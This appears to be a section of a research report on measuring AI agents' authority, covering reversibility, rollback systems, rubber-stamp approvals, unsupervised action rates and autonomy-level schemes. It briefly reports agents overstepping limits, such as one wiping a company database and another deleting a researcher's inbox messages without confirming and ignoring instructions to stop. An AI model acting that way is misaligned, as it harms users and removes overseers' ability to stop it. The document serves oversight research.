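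The measure also treats all states as equally important, which distorts the scale. In a folder of ten files with no backups, deleting one file makes half of the 1,024 possible states unreachable, for a score of 0.5. Deleting all ten makes 1,023 states unreachable, for a score of 0.999, so a loss ten times as large scores only about twice as high. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, but someone would have to choose the weights.

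The comparison with inaction is more useful for an index than the formula. In another test, agents whose penalty compared the world with its starting state took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt because a customer eating it would be irreversible. Comparing with inaction removed this incentive. An assessor should likewise not blame an agent for deleting a file that a scheduled clean-up would have deleted that night.

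### Systems that undo what agents do

Patil and colleagues argued in 2024 that people can check the results of an agent's actions more easily than they can review its proposals, provided they can undo the bad actions. For actions people can't undo, the fallback was "damage confinement", such as letting an agent read email but not send it. In an index, this confinement lowers the score for breadth of access but doesn't change the irreversibility score for sending an email.

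Under certain conditions, later systems can undo an agent's actions while adding little to the time its tasks take. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves copies of an agent's files and running programs. For remote services, which it cannot copy, it records a compensating action for each change, such as writing a database row's old values back. In system and database administration tasks, this added 1 to 3 per cent to completion time. The method requires the agent's local tools to run in an isolated environment, and it covers only remote changes for which a compensating action exists. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent restored to a saved state may also repeat an external action, such as a payment, unless the system has recorded that it already took place.

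Rollback mechanisms remain rare in the research literature. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found one of any kind in 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms for external effects such as payments were even rarer.

Agents are also unreliable at recovering from faults. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated a common fault, in which a service completes a change but its confirmation never arrives. Two small open models completed 84 per cent of tasks without the fault. When it occurred in tasks they could otherwise do, they finished only 47 per cent correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 finished about 21 per cent correctly when they simply tried again, and they often failed because they had made the same change twice. The rate rose to 97 per cent when every service could recognise a repeated request. Recovery in these tests depended more on the services than on the model, so a reversibility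 score has to be based on the deployment.

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, studied agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They steered each agent off course and checked whether it returned to an earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model they tested, did so without being asked less than 1 per cent of the time. Explicitly asking agents to restore the earlier state raised success by about 18 percentage points on average, but even the best models often failed. An undo function should therefore lower an agent's grade only if someone has tested it and it works without the agent deciding to use it.

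Another approach is to block irreversible actions. Kang and colleagues built a system that refuses a tool call when it finds no good enough way to undo the call's effects. Across six models and three kinds of customer-service task, the system improved average task scores in 8 of 18 combinations. Stronger models often did worse with it, and the scores do not measure how much harm it prevented.

An index would need a grade for every tool, and Waghmare and Sufi have made a start by sorting 536 tools into five classes. Of the 203 that change something, they class 115 as irreversible and only 31 as exactly restorable. These classes are provisional. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI help, 75 of the new ratings matched the original class and 67 were more severe. Agents seem to use irreversible tools rarely, since Anthropic judged only 0.8 per cent of the actions in its records irreversible.

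Their experiments also show that a successful undo can do damage. After an agent mistakenly edited a file, someone else changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the mistake but erased the other person's work every time. A merge that compared the versions kept that work, but left the decision to a person when both edits affected the same line. Any assessment of a repair should count the later work it destroys.

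### Undoing an action and revoking a grant

Undoing an action removes its effects, while revoking a grant prevents further actions. The programmer from the earlier example can cancel the GitHub assistant's access token in a minute, but any private code the assistant has published stays public. An engineer can restore a deleted database but forget to change the password the agent used to delete it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) treats snapshots, message retraction and access revocation as solutions to different problems, and recommends planning for each before deployment.

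Revoking an agent's authority can be expensive even when disabling the agent is easy. Suppose 12 clerks handled a firm's refunds before an agent took over, and two years later only two of them remain. A manager can still disable the agent with one click, but most customers would then get no refund. An assessor can grade this on the same scale, as the share of the work that the firm would still have to leave with the agent after spending a given amount of time and money. In the first week, the two clerks can take back a sixth of the work, so the grade is 0.83. If the firm can hire and train two clerks a month, the grade falls to 0.5 after two months and to 0 after five, at the cost of ten more salaries.

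The grade for revocation can rise for years as dependence on the agent grows, even if the agent's permissions stay the same and every refund remains easy to reverse. An index should grade revocation separately from the reversibility of actions, because measuring reversibility alone would not capture this dependence, which resembles the difficulty of replacing a supplier.

### Whether reversibility belongs to the action

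One objection to grading actions at all is that reversibility depends on who notices a mistake, and when. Cancelling the coffee is free if the manager checks within an hour but costs $150 the next day. Patil and colleagues warn that when feedback comes late, further changes may build on the error. Sometimes a mistake happens too fast for anyone to notice in time. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Reversibility also depends on the software. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab that contained unsaved text in a simple form, reopening the tab recovered the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

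Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, take the opposite view, that reversibility is a property of the available actions. They hold that it depends on what the tool does and how hard the action is to undo in practice, regardless of who authorises it, so they place it on a separate scale from autonomy. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly assigns each task a reversibility ratio that depends on the task's tools and is known before the agent starts.

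Safin and Balta are right about authorisation, since a manager's approval doesn't make an email any easier to recall. But the cost of rolling an action back depends on when it is done. In the shopping example, it is 3 before the item ships and 12 afterwards. An action in a given deployment therefore has a curve of rollback cost against delay, which depends on things like backups and suppliers' terms. The people watching the agent determine only how long the delay is.

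Using the same delays for every deployment, such as an hour, a day and a month, makes the reversibility grades comparable. Using each deployment's own typical delay would better reflect the losses a firm should expect, but it would count better monitoring twice, under reversibility and under the rate of unsupervised action. With fixed delays, the grade for the nine-second deletion would depend on the company's backups, and the lack of time to stop it would count under unsupervised action.

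## The rate of unsupervised action

The fourth component is the number of unsupervised actions a system takes per unit of time. An action is unsupervised if no person has a real chance to stop it. A person has that chance only if they can see what the action will do, have time to judge it before it takes effect, and have the power to prevent it. The coding agent that wiped a company's database in nine seconds, for example, finished before anyone could have read the command.

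An assessor also has to decide what counts as one action. Tool calls are easy to count, but as with tools, the count depends on how the work is packaged. One script can make the same changes as a thousand separate calls. Counting effects on resources, as Wei and Xiong do, avoids this problem but requires more detailed records.

### What counts as supervision

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. These practitioners oversee agents by setting limits in advance, watching the work as it happens and reviewing it afterwards. Only some of these methods count as supervision for this component.

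Advance approval counts as supervision if the reviewer could examine the specific action, but approval of a whole class of actions usually doesn't. A manager who authorises a $40 payment to a named supplier on the first of each month has already judged every payment the agent will make under that rule. But a rule that lets a coding agent run any Python program leaves all the important choices to the agent. Such a rule is part of the agent's granted authority, and the agent's actions under it are unsupervised unless someone is watching.

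Live monitoring counts as supervision when an action takes effect slowly enough to interrupt. Someone watching an agent spend ten minutes editing a draft web page can stop it before it publishes the page, but someone watching the database deletion could only have stopped the agent's next action. The interruption also has to work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an incident in which a safety researcher instructed an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without confirming and did not stop when told to.

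Review doesn't count as supervision if the action has already taken effect. It may lead to a repair, but the index gives credit for that under reversibility. A company can make the review count by delaying the effect, for instance by holding each payment for an hour while a clerk checks the queue.

### One reviewer and 1,000 actions an hour

If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to examine each one, the reviewer can examine at most 120 an hour, or 12 per cent. What happens to the other actions depends on whether the agent waits for approval and whether the reviewer hurries.

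| Arrangement | Actions taken per hour | Actions with a recorded approval | Unsupervised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does not wait, reviewer examines what they can | 1,000 | 120 | 880 |
| Agent waits, reviewer approves everything in 3.6 seconds each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent waits, reviewer takes 30 seconds each | 120 | 120 | 0 |

The first row assumes that the reviewer sees those 120 actions before they take effect. In the second, the company's records show that a human approved every action, but the reviewer had no real chance to judge any of them. In the third, the supervision is real, but the agent's output falls by 88 per cent, and the company would need nine reviewers to restore it.

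Sorting the actions takes less work. If only 100 of the 1,000 change anything outside the agent's own workspace, one reviewer has time to check those 100. But the sorting has to be reliable, and the agent shouldn't do it itself.

The shortage of reviewing time is already noticeable at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

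### How carefully people review

People often spend much less than 30 seconds on a decision. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day in which an assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to decide on every action spent about 8 seconds on each, or 142 seconds in total. They approved 40 per cent of the requests that went beyond the task. This is only weak evidence that they were careless. Many users might welcome a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 per cent allowed, and only 21 per cent allowed a public post about the user's travels.

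Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid testers in which one permission prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product.

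People approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. That rate alone cannot show whether they are really reviewing the requests. A company could test its own reviewers by planting a dangerous request and seeing whether they reject it, which would help it judge whether their approvals should count as supervision.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to review its actions with the same care. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code. The share was 70 per cent among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, and 43 per cent among those who did not. These figures are self-reports from volunteers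 who do not represent developers in general.

The prompts are part of the problem. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of these and uninformative prompts to 31, with some overlap. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

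Software can also review actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands testers saw. No person has a chance to stop the actions it allows, so they are unsupervised under the definition used here. A company that switches from careful manual approval to auto mode will raise its rate of unsupervised action, even if fewer dangerous commands get through.

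A check that misses one dangerous command in nine makes harm less likely but doesn't remove the agent's authority to cause it, so it doesn't justify a lower score for breadth. The index would therefore still record an increase in authority, and anyone who wants to know whether the company has become safer needs a separate measure of harm.

### Anthropic's usage records

Anthropic's February 2026 study comparing test results with actual use also contains detailed evidence on supervision. For the first of the study's two parts, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies build products on its models. Claude then rated each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that an error would have no consequences, and a score of 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant following explicit instructions,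 and high autonomy meant operating independently.

Anthropic then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while automated checks on the health of computer systems scored 1.1 and 8.0. Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements.

About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of calls. This share was 67 per cent for complex work and 87 per cent for the simplest tasks. Of all the calls, 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible.

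The second part used records from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent. A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.

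Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but an interruption does not show that the user prevented anything. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Claude also stopped to ask questions, more often than people interrupted it. When it stops before a consequential action, the user has a chance to refuse. But if nothing forces the agent to ask, the user has that chance only when the agent stops on its own.

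The longest turns, measured at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

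The most relevant result for an index is that 27 per cent of calls had no apparent human involvement. The true share may be higher, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, and because involvement "in some way" is a looser standard than a real chance to stop the action. It may also be lower, because Anthropic could not see later reviews in its customers' systems. Some of the calls were probably simulations. The sample covers a single provider and gives extra weight to work that requires many calls, such as programming.

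The study also reports shares, not rates. If 27 per cent of each agent's actions are unsupervised, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day takes 270 unsupervised actions, while one that takes a million takes 270,000.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), came closer to measuring the rate of unsupervised action by counting actions per prompt. In about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, each user prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes to over 100. The average was about 5 for novices and 12 for experts. The count excludes non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity and the part people are least likely to be watching.

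The follow-up did not repeat the February measures of approval, which are now out of date. By the summer of 2026, 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and in August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how well people can oversee and intervene in what agents do on the company's own systems, which may provide more recent figures.

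### What organisations say about their agents

Surveys cover many more organisations than one provider's records can, but most of those from 2026 come from companies that sell security products. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70 per cent of whom said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Although 84 per cent claimed they could see how AI systems access their data, only 49 per cent could see and audit every action an agent takes. An executive of the security company Illumio interprets the results in the article, which suggests a commercial connection.

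Only 14 per cent of the security professionals surveyed by Darktrace, another security company, let AI act independently to fix problems in their security operations centres, and 70 per cent required human approval. This result is very different from the first survey's, but the two are compatible because the questions differ. An organisation that has dropped the approval step for scheduling meetings could answer yes to the first survey and still require approval for every change to its defences.

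The closest match to the definition of unsupervised action is in Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), produced with the security vendor Netskope. The report states that 91 per cent of organisations learn what an agent did only after it has acted. This implies that they review actions afterwards at best, although an organisation might give this answer even if only one of its many agents is unwatched.

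Two other surveys suggest that many organisations could not calculate the rate. Rubrik Zero Labs, part of the data-security company Rubrik, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders for *The State of the Agent*. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that only 23 per cent said they had full visibility into their agents, and that Rubrik's researchers thought even this figure was probably too high. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey report commissioned by the agent-security company Zenity, found that agents often exceed their intended permissions. Only 8 per cent of respondents said their agents never do so, and 16 per cent were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents.

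All of these surveys count organisations, so they cannot show how many actions agents take per hour. They are better evidence that the records needed to work this out are missing. In the academic survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20 per cent of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

### A score for initiative and consultation

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, propose a score for supply-chain agents that software can calculate from a log of tasks. The initiative rate, IR, is the share of tasks that the agent generated itself. The consultation rate, CR, is the share on which it asked someone else for information, preferences or approval. The score is a weighted sum:

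AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR), where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1

Suppose an agent carries out 100 tasks. It created 60 of them and consulted someone on 20. If the share of tasks it created and the share it carried out without consulting anyone are weighted equally, its score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7.

Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in a simulated game in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order beer from one another. They ran it 240 times with prompts that encouraged different degrees of independence, and the scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97. Higher scores were associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, with no clear effect for the factory or the wholesaler. Trumpler and colleagues conclude that a firm should set an agent's autonomy deliberately instead of maximising it.

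The score has weaknesses as a measure of unsupervised action. The simulated user in the game approved every request so that its answers would not influence the agents, but each approval still counted as a consultation. If the agent in the example consulted this user on all 100 tasks, its score would fall from 0.7 to 0.3 even though nobody had judged its requests. The score also has no unit of time, so the agent would still score 0.7 if it carried out ten times as many tasks a day in the same proportions.

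The third problem is that adding initiative to consultation can give the same score to agents under very different supervision. With equal weights, an agent that creates all its own tasks but asks about every one scores 0.5, and so does an agent that only carries out assigned tasks and never asks about them. If consultation gives a person a real chance to refuse, all of the first agent's actions are supervised, while the second may act entirely without supervision. The consultation rate is useful for this component if an assessor can check that the consultations are real, but initiative belongs in a measure of autonomy.

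### Why run length is a poor substitute

Run length is easy to measure, but it is an imperfect guide to how much an AI system does without a person. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and several agents working in parallel finish it sooner still. Anthropic cites both effects as limitations of turn length as a measure, and notes that one version of its Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times faster than the regular version. Suppose a task takes 600 unsupervised actions, the agents' speed depends only on the model, and they can divide the work evenly.

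| Set-up | Run length | Unsupervised actions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60 minutes | 10 |
| One agent on a model 2.5 times faster | 24 minutes | 25 |
| Five agents on the faster model | 4.8 minutes | 125 |

Run length falls by 92 per cent, and the rate becomes 12.5 times as high. Real projects already use more agents than this. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes 16 agents working on the same code without active human intervention.

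Run length can also overstate an agent's rate of unsupervised action. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide for themselves when to act. An agent that checks a mailbox every hour and sends two messages a day has a very low rate, even though its run never ends.

The unit of time also matters. If the user gives the agents in the table only one task a day, all three set-ups take 600 unsupervised actions a day, but not at the same rate. If a person needs two minutes to notice a problem and stop the work, the single agent takes 20 actions in that time and the team of five takes 250. An index therefore needs a count over a fixed period, such as a day, to show how much happens without supervision, and the highest rate within that period, to show how much could go wrong before someone reacts.

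## What autonomy levels measure and what they leave out

Autonomy levels rank systems by how their designers meant people to supervise them. An assessor may know this even without a record of a system's unsupervised actions. Engineers used autonomy levels for decades before applying them to AI agents.

### From undersea vehicles to cars

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers who studied the remote control of undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. If supervision requires a real chance to stop an action, levels 7 and above are unsupervised, and whether level 6 is supervised depends on the length of the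 veto period. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

A single autonomy level does not show which parts of a task the computer does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore graded four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A bank's fraud system might gather and analyse information without help but leave a clerk to decide whether to freeze an account.

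Carmakers use a simpler scale. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the car does all the driving, but a person must take over when alerted. At level 4, no one needs to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within certain conditions, and at level 5 those limits no longer apply.

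SAE International's driving automation levels describe intended roles, so a driver who ignores the road while using level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver. The manufacturer determines the level, and SAE notes that nobody can derive it from observation alone. Level 4 covers vehicles as different as a shuttle on a fixed route across a corporate campus and a van that delivers supplies throughout a city's business district.

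A machine can also work without human help and not be highly autonomous, as a washing machine does during a wash cycle. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, used this example to explain why they scored robots and other unmanned vehicles on three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. The human independence score depends partly on the share of time a person spends interacting with the system, which is 66 to 95 per cent at level 1 and 6 to 35 per cent at level 7.

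The working group behind ALFUS, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored, considered combining the scores on its three axes into one number. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 add up to the same total as 2, 5 and 8, and the group left open whether that total meant anything. It generally thought a single number would oversimplify. ALFUS also measures how difficult a job a system can handle, so Huang and colleagues expect less risk when a system's scores meet or exceed what its mission requires. A measure of authority, by contrast, has to rise with what the system can affect, even when the system handles its job well.

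### User roles and agency

Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" still has no standard definition. The schemes for grading agents also differ in what they grade. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang rank agents by the role left to the user (whoever makes the initial request). Safin and Balta adopt these roles with small changes and add a second scale for agency, which is what the agent can perceive and affect.

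| Level | Autonomy: the user's role | Agency: what the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans and decides, and calls on the agent for help | Work only with the material it receives |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Use local tools that cannot reach other systems |
| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback to an agent that plans and does the work | Read external sources |
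| 4 | Approver: removes obstacles, supplies passwords and signs off consequential actions | Make external changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts |
| 5 | Observer: reads the logs and has only an emergency off-switch | Make external changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the roles with an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI. The model, tools and computer stay the same at all five levels, so breadth of access has no effect on the level. At level 2, the user edits the agent's plan and does the data analysis. At level 4, the agent chooses its own data sets and interrupts the user only for things like a login or confirmation of the final report's format.

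The "user" in these autonomy levels can be another AI agent, which limits what a level shows about human supervision. Suppose a customer-service agent at level 5 asks a refund agent at level 4 to pay a customer. The refund agent waits for approval from its user, which is the customer-service agent. It has behaved as its level requires, but no person had a chance to stop the payment.

Feng and colleagues would check a developer's claimed autonomy level by running the agent on a set of tasks, first without help, then with approvals only, then with increasing human involvement until it reached a chosen success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate would determine the level. This test partly measures capability, which they otherwise keep separate from autonomy. An agent that gets most tasks wrong would fail the first round and receive a lower level, even if it works all day unsupervised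 and consults no one.

The agency scale covers some of what the roles omit, because it separates reading from writing and actions that are easy to reverse from those that are hard to reverse. But for Safin and Balta, a new tool increases agency only if it expands what the agent can accomplish for the task at hand. On that reading, the GitHub assistant's power to change code would not raise its agency while it summarises issues, so the scale would miss the excess permissions that an attacker could use.

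The boundary between levels 4 and 5 is also hard to apply. Safin and Balta give a worked example in which an agent at a public-sector organisation classifies incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. They put the emails at level 4 and note that the recipients can correct mistakes. But if a misdirected document contains personal data, the recipient cannot undo the disclosure.

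The same agent sends a document without review when its classifier is confident and refers it to an expert when it isn't, so the agent moves between autonomy levels 5 and 4 from one document to the next. Neither level shows how many documents went out unreviewed.

### A four-part profile

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades each agent from 0 to 5 on four properties. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without outside direction, and efficacy is how much it can affect its environment. Goal complexity depends on the steps and subgoals the agent can manage, and generality depends on the range of tasks it can do.

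| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Efficacy is the grade closest to authority. It combines the agent's degree of control with the kind of environment it works in:

| Degree of control | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
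|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people who interpret or act on its output. In a physical one, it handles tangible objects directly. An agent that moves money through a bank's software fits neither definition, because it makes the payment without a person acting on its output and handles no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a system that recommends trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars, but their matrix has no obvious place for the second. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 for efficacy although it has no tools, so the score includes influence as well as authority.

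They suggest empowerment, the measure of distinguishable outcomes, as one way to grade control, with cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Empowerment in bits has no fixed maximum, so an assessor would first have to choose what counts as 1. They also acknowledge that speed, scale and reversibility could improve the matrix, but leave these refinements for later. Reversibility is one of the four components of authority, and another, the rate of unsupervised action, depends on speed.

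A model's profile can change greatly when a developer gives it new tools, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour reassessing it regularly for each deployment.

### Reading the code instead of running the agent

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) grade the software that surrounds a model without running that software. They use five attributes, two concerning impact and three concerning oversight. They tested the method on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents.

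| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Isolated container | Internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a maximum number of rounds | No set end |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
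| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Much of the evidence about a system's autonomy is in a few configuration settings. AutoGen, for example, lets a developer set human input to "always", "terminate" or "never". Three researchers graded ten applications this way. Eight received the highest grade for actions, seven received it for environment, and seven never consulted the user.

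The method requires few resources and cannot trigger a harmful action, so assessors could apply it to thousands of public projects. Agreement among raters was 0.64 overall, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It was lowest, at 0.30, for actions, the attribute that bears most directly on breadth of access. Developers can write their own tools or add other frameworks, which makes it difficult to tell from the code what an application can do.

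Code also reveals little about how an application behaves in use. An application may consult the user through one agent while several others work without asking. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click, and conclude that it may depend on what each approval covers. The code often doesn't include the login the application will use, so one copy of a program may have access to a test account and an identical copy to a company's bank account.

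### Two agents at the same level

Suppose a company runs two agents. One emails reminders to people who have meetings that day, about 50 messages in all. The other trades the company's cash reserve and places about 2,000 orders a day, with a hard limit of $1 million. Both use the same framework inside an isolated container, act without asking anyone and keep logs. Staff can read the logs and switch either agent off. An assessor would probably grade them as follows:

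| Scheme | Reminder agent | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 5 | Level 5 |
| Safin and Balta | Autonomy 5, agency 4 | Autonomy 5, agency 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy 4, efficacy 2, goal complexity 1, generality 1 | Autonomy 4, efficacy 3 or 4, goal complexity 4, generality 1 |
| Cihon and colleagues | Middle on four attributes, higher on human involvement | The same |

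The user roles don't separate the agents. Code inspection doesn't either, because the tools for sending an email and placing an order are both ready-made for specific actions. The agency scale puts the agents one step apart. The four-part profile separates them most clearly, but the largest difference is in goal complexity, which is a poor guide to authority. A simple program that sold the whole reserve at once would score as low on goal complexity as the reminder agent.

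None of the schemes records the $1 million limit or the 2,000 orders. A comparison with the four components shows that these omissions are general:

| Scheme | Breadth of access | Resources | Reversibility | Unsupervised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | No | No | No | Intended role only |
| SAE International | Only whether driving conditions are limited | No | No | Intended role only |
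| ALFUS | No | No | No | Share of time with human interaction |
| Feng and colleagues | No | No | No | Intended role only |
| Safin and Balta | Reading or writing | No | One dividing line | Intended role only |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Roughly, through efficacy | No | Indirectly, through the environment | Intended role only |
| Cihon and colleagues | Three grades | Limits on computing power only | No | Whether the code asks for input |

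Every scheme covers supervision in some way, but none counts unsupervised actions over time or measures money. An index could borrow Safin and Balta's distinction between reading and writing for its breadth component, but it would have to get measures of resources and rates from elsewhere.

### The case for levels

Levels are much easier to assign than an index's components are to measure. A developer knows whether an agent waits for approval, and can state its level before it has taken any action. An index that relies on activity records cannot yet measure a new deployment's rate of unsupervised action. Users can also learn their intended role from an agent's level, such as whether they need to keep watching it.

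Lawmakers and companies can base rules on autonomy levels. SAE International says one purpose of its levels is to help define the scope of laws and regulations, although the levels themselves impose no requirements. For AI agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough when autonomy is restricted, while highly autonomous agents may need continuous monitoring and a way to override them.

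Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body with evidence, called an "autonomy case", that the agent stays at or below a given level. That body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers could then check the certificate before connecting their own agents to the certified one.

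Levels also avoid false precision. A score of 4.4 encourages readers to compare it with a 4.3 elsewhere, whereas level 4 means only that a system ranks above level 3. The code-inspection results suggest that coarse levels are sensible, since raters struggled to agree on three grades for actions and would be unlikely to agree more often on a hundred. A level may be all that a regulator needs for a rule that depends only on whether a person must approve certain actions.

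### Where levels fail as a measure of authority

A level describes an agent's design, so it doesn't change with how much the agent does. An agent that waits for approval belongs at level 4 even if its reviewer has to approve 1,000 requests an hour. Feng and colleagues list the prevention of rubber-stamping as an open question. They also note that an agent that can earn money by itself after one simple approval poses similar risks to one that needs no approval. Agents at neighbouring levels can therefore pose nearly equal risks, while the reminder and trading agents pose very different risks despite sharing a level.

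Levels cannot be added across agents. Two agents at level 2 do not amount to one at level 4. A company could usefully report that it has 1,500 agents at level 2 and 500 at level 5, but to combine those counts into a total score, it would have to decide how many level 2 agents equal one level 5 agent. Averaging ranks is already a problem, and the average level would also stay the same if the company doubled the number of agents at both levels.

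The most serious problem for tracking authority over time is that authority can grow a great deal within one level. If the board raises the trading agent's daily limit from $1 million to $10 million, every grade in the comparison stays the same. A research assistant that can read one private repository has the same agency level as one that can read ten thousand. The problem is worst at the top level, where an agent can gain any amount of authority without changing level. Eight of the ten AutoGen applications already had the highest grade for actions in early 2025, so later assessments could not have shown any increase in what those eight could do.

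Renewing certificates would solve only part of this problem. Feng and colleagues would require a new certificate when an agent's technical specification or environment changes, for instance when it gains a tool that can alter a database, which would alert the outside body to some new kinds of access. A higher trading limit at the bank would not change the model, prompts or tools, so it might not trigger a renewal. Even if it did, the outside body would test how the agent interacts with its user, find no change and certify the same level.

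## Ways of combining the components into one number

An index that measures resources in dollars could record an increase in an agent's trading limit, which autonomy levels miss. But the other components use different units: breadth is a number of systems, irreversibility is a share, and unsupervised action is a number per day. The index's designers have to choose how to combine these into one number, and their choice can determine which agent scores highest.

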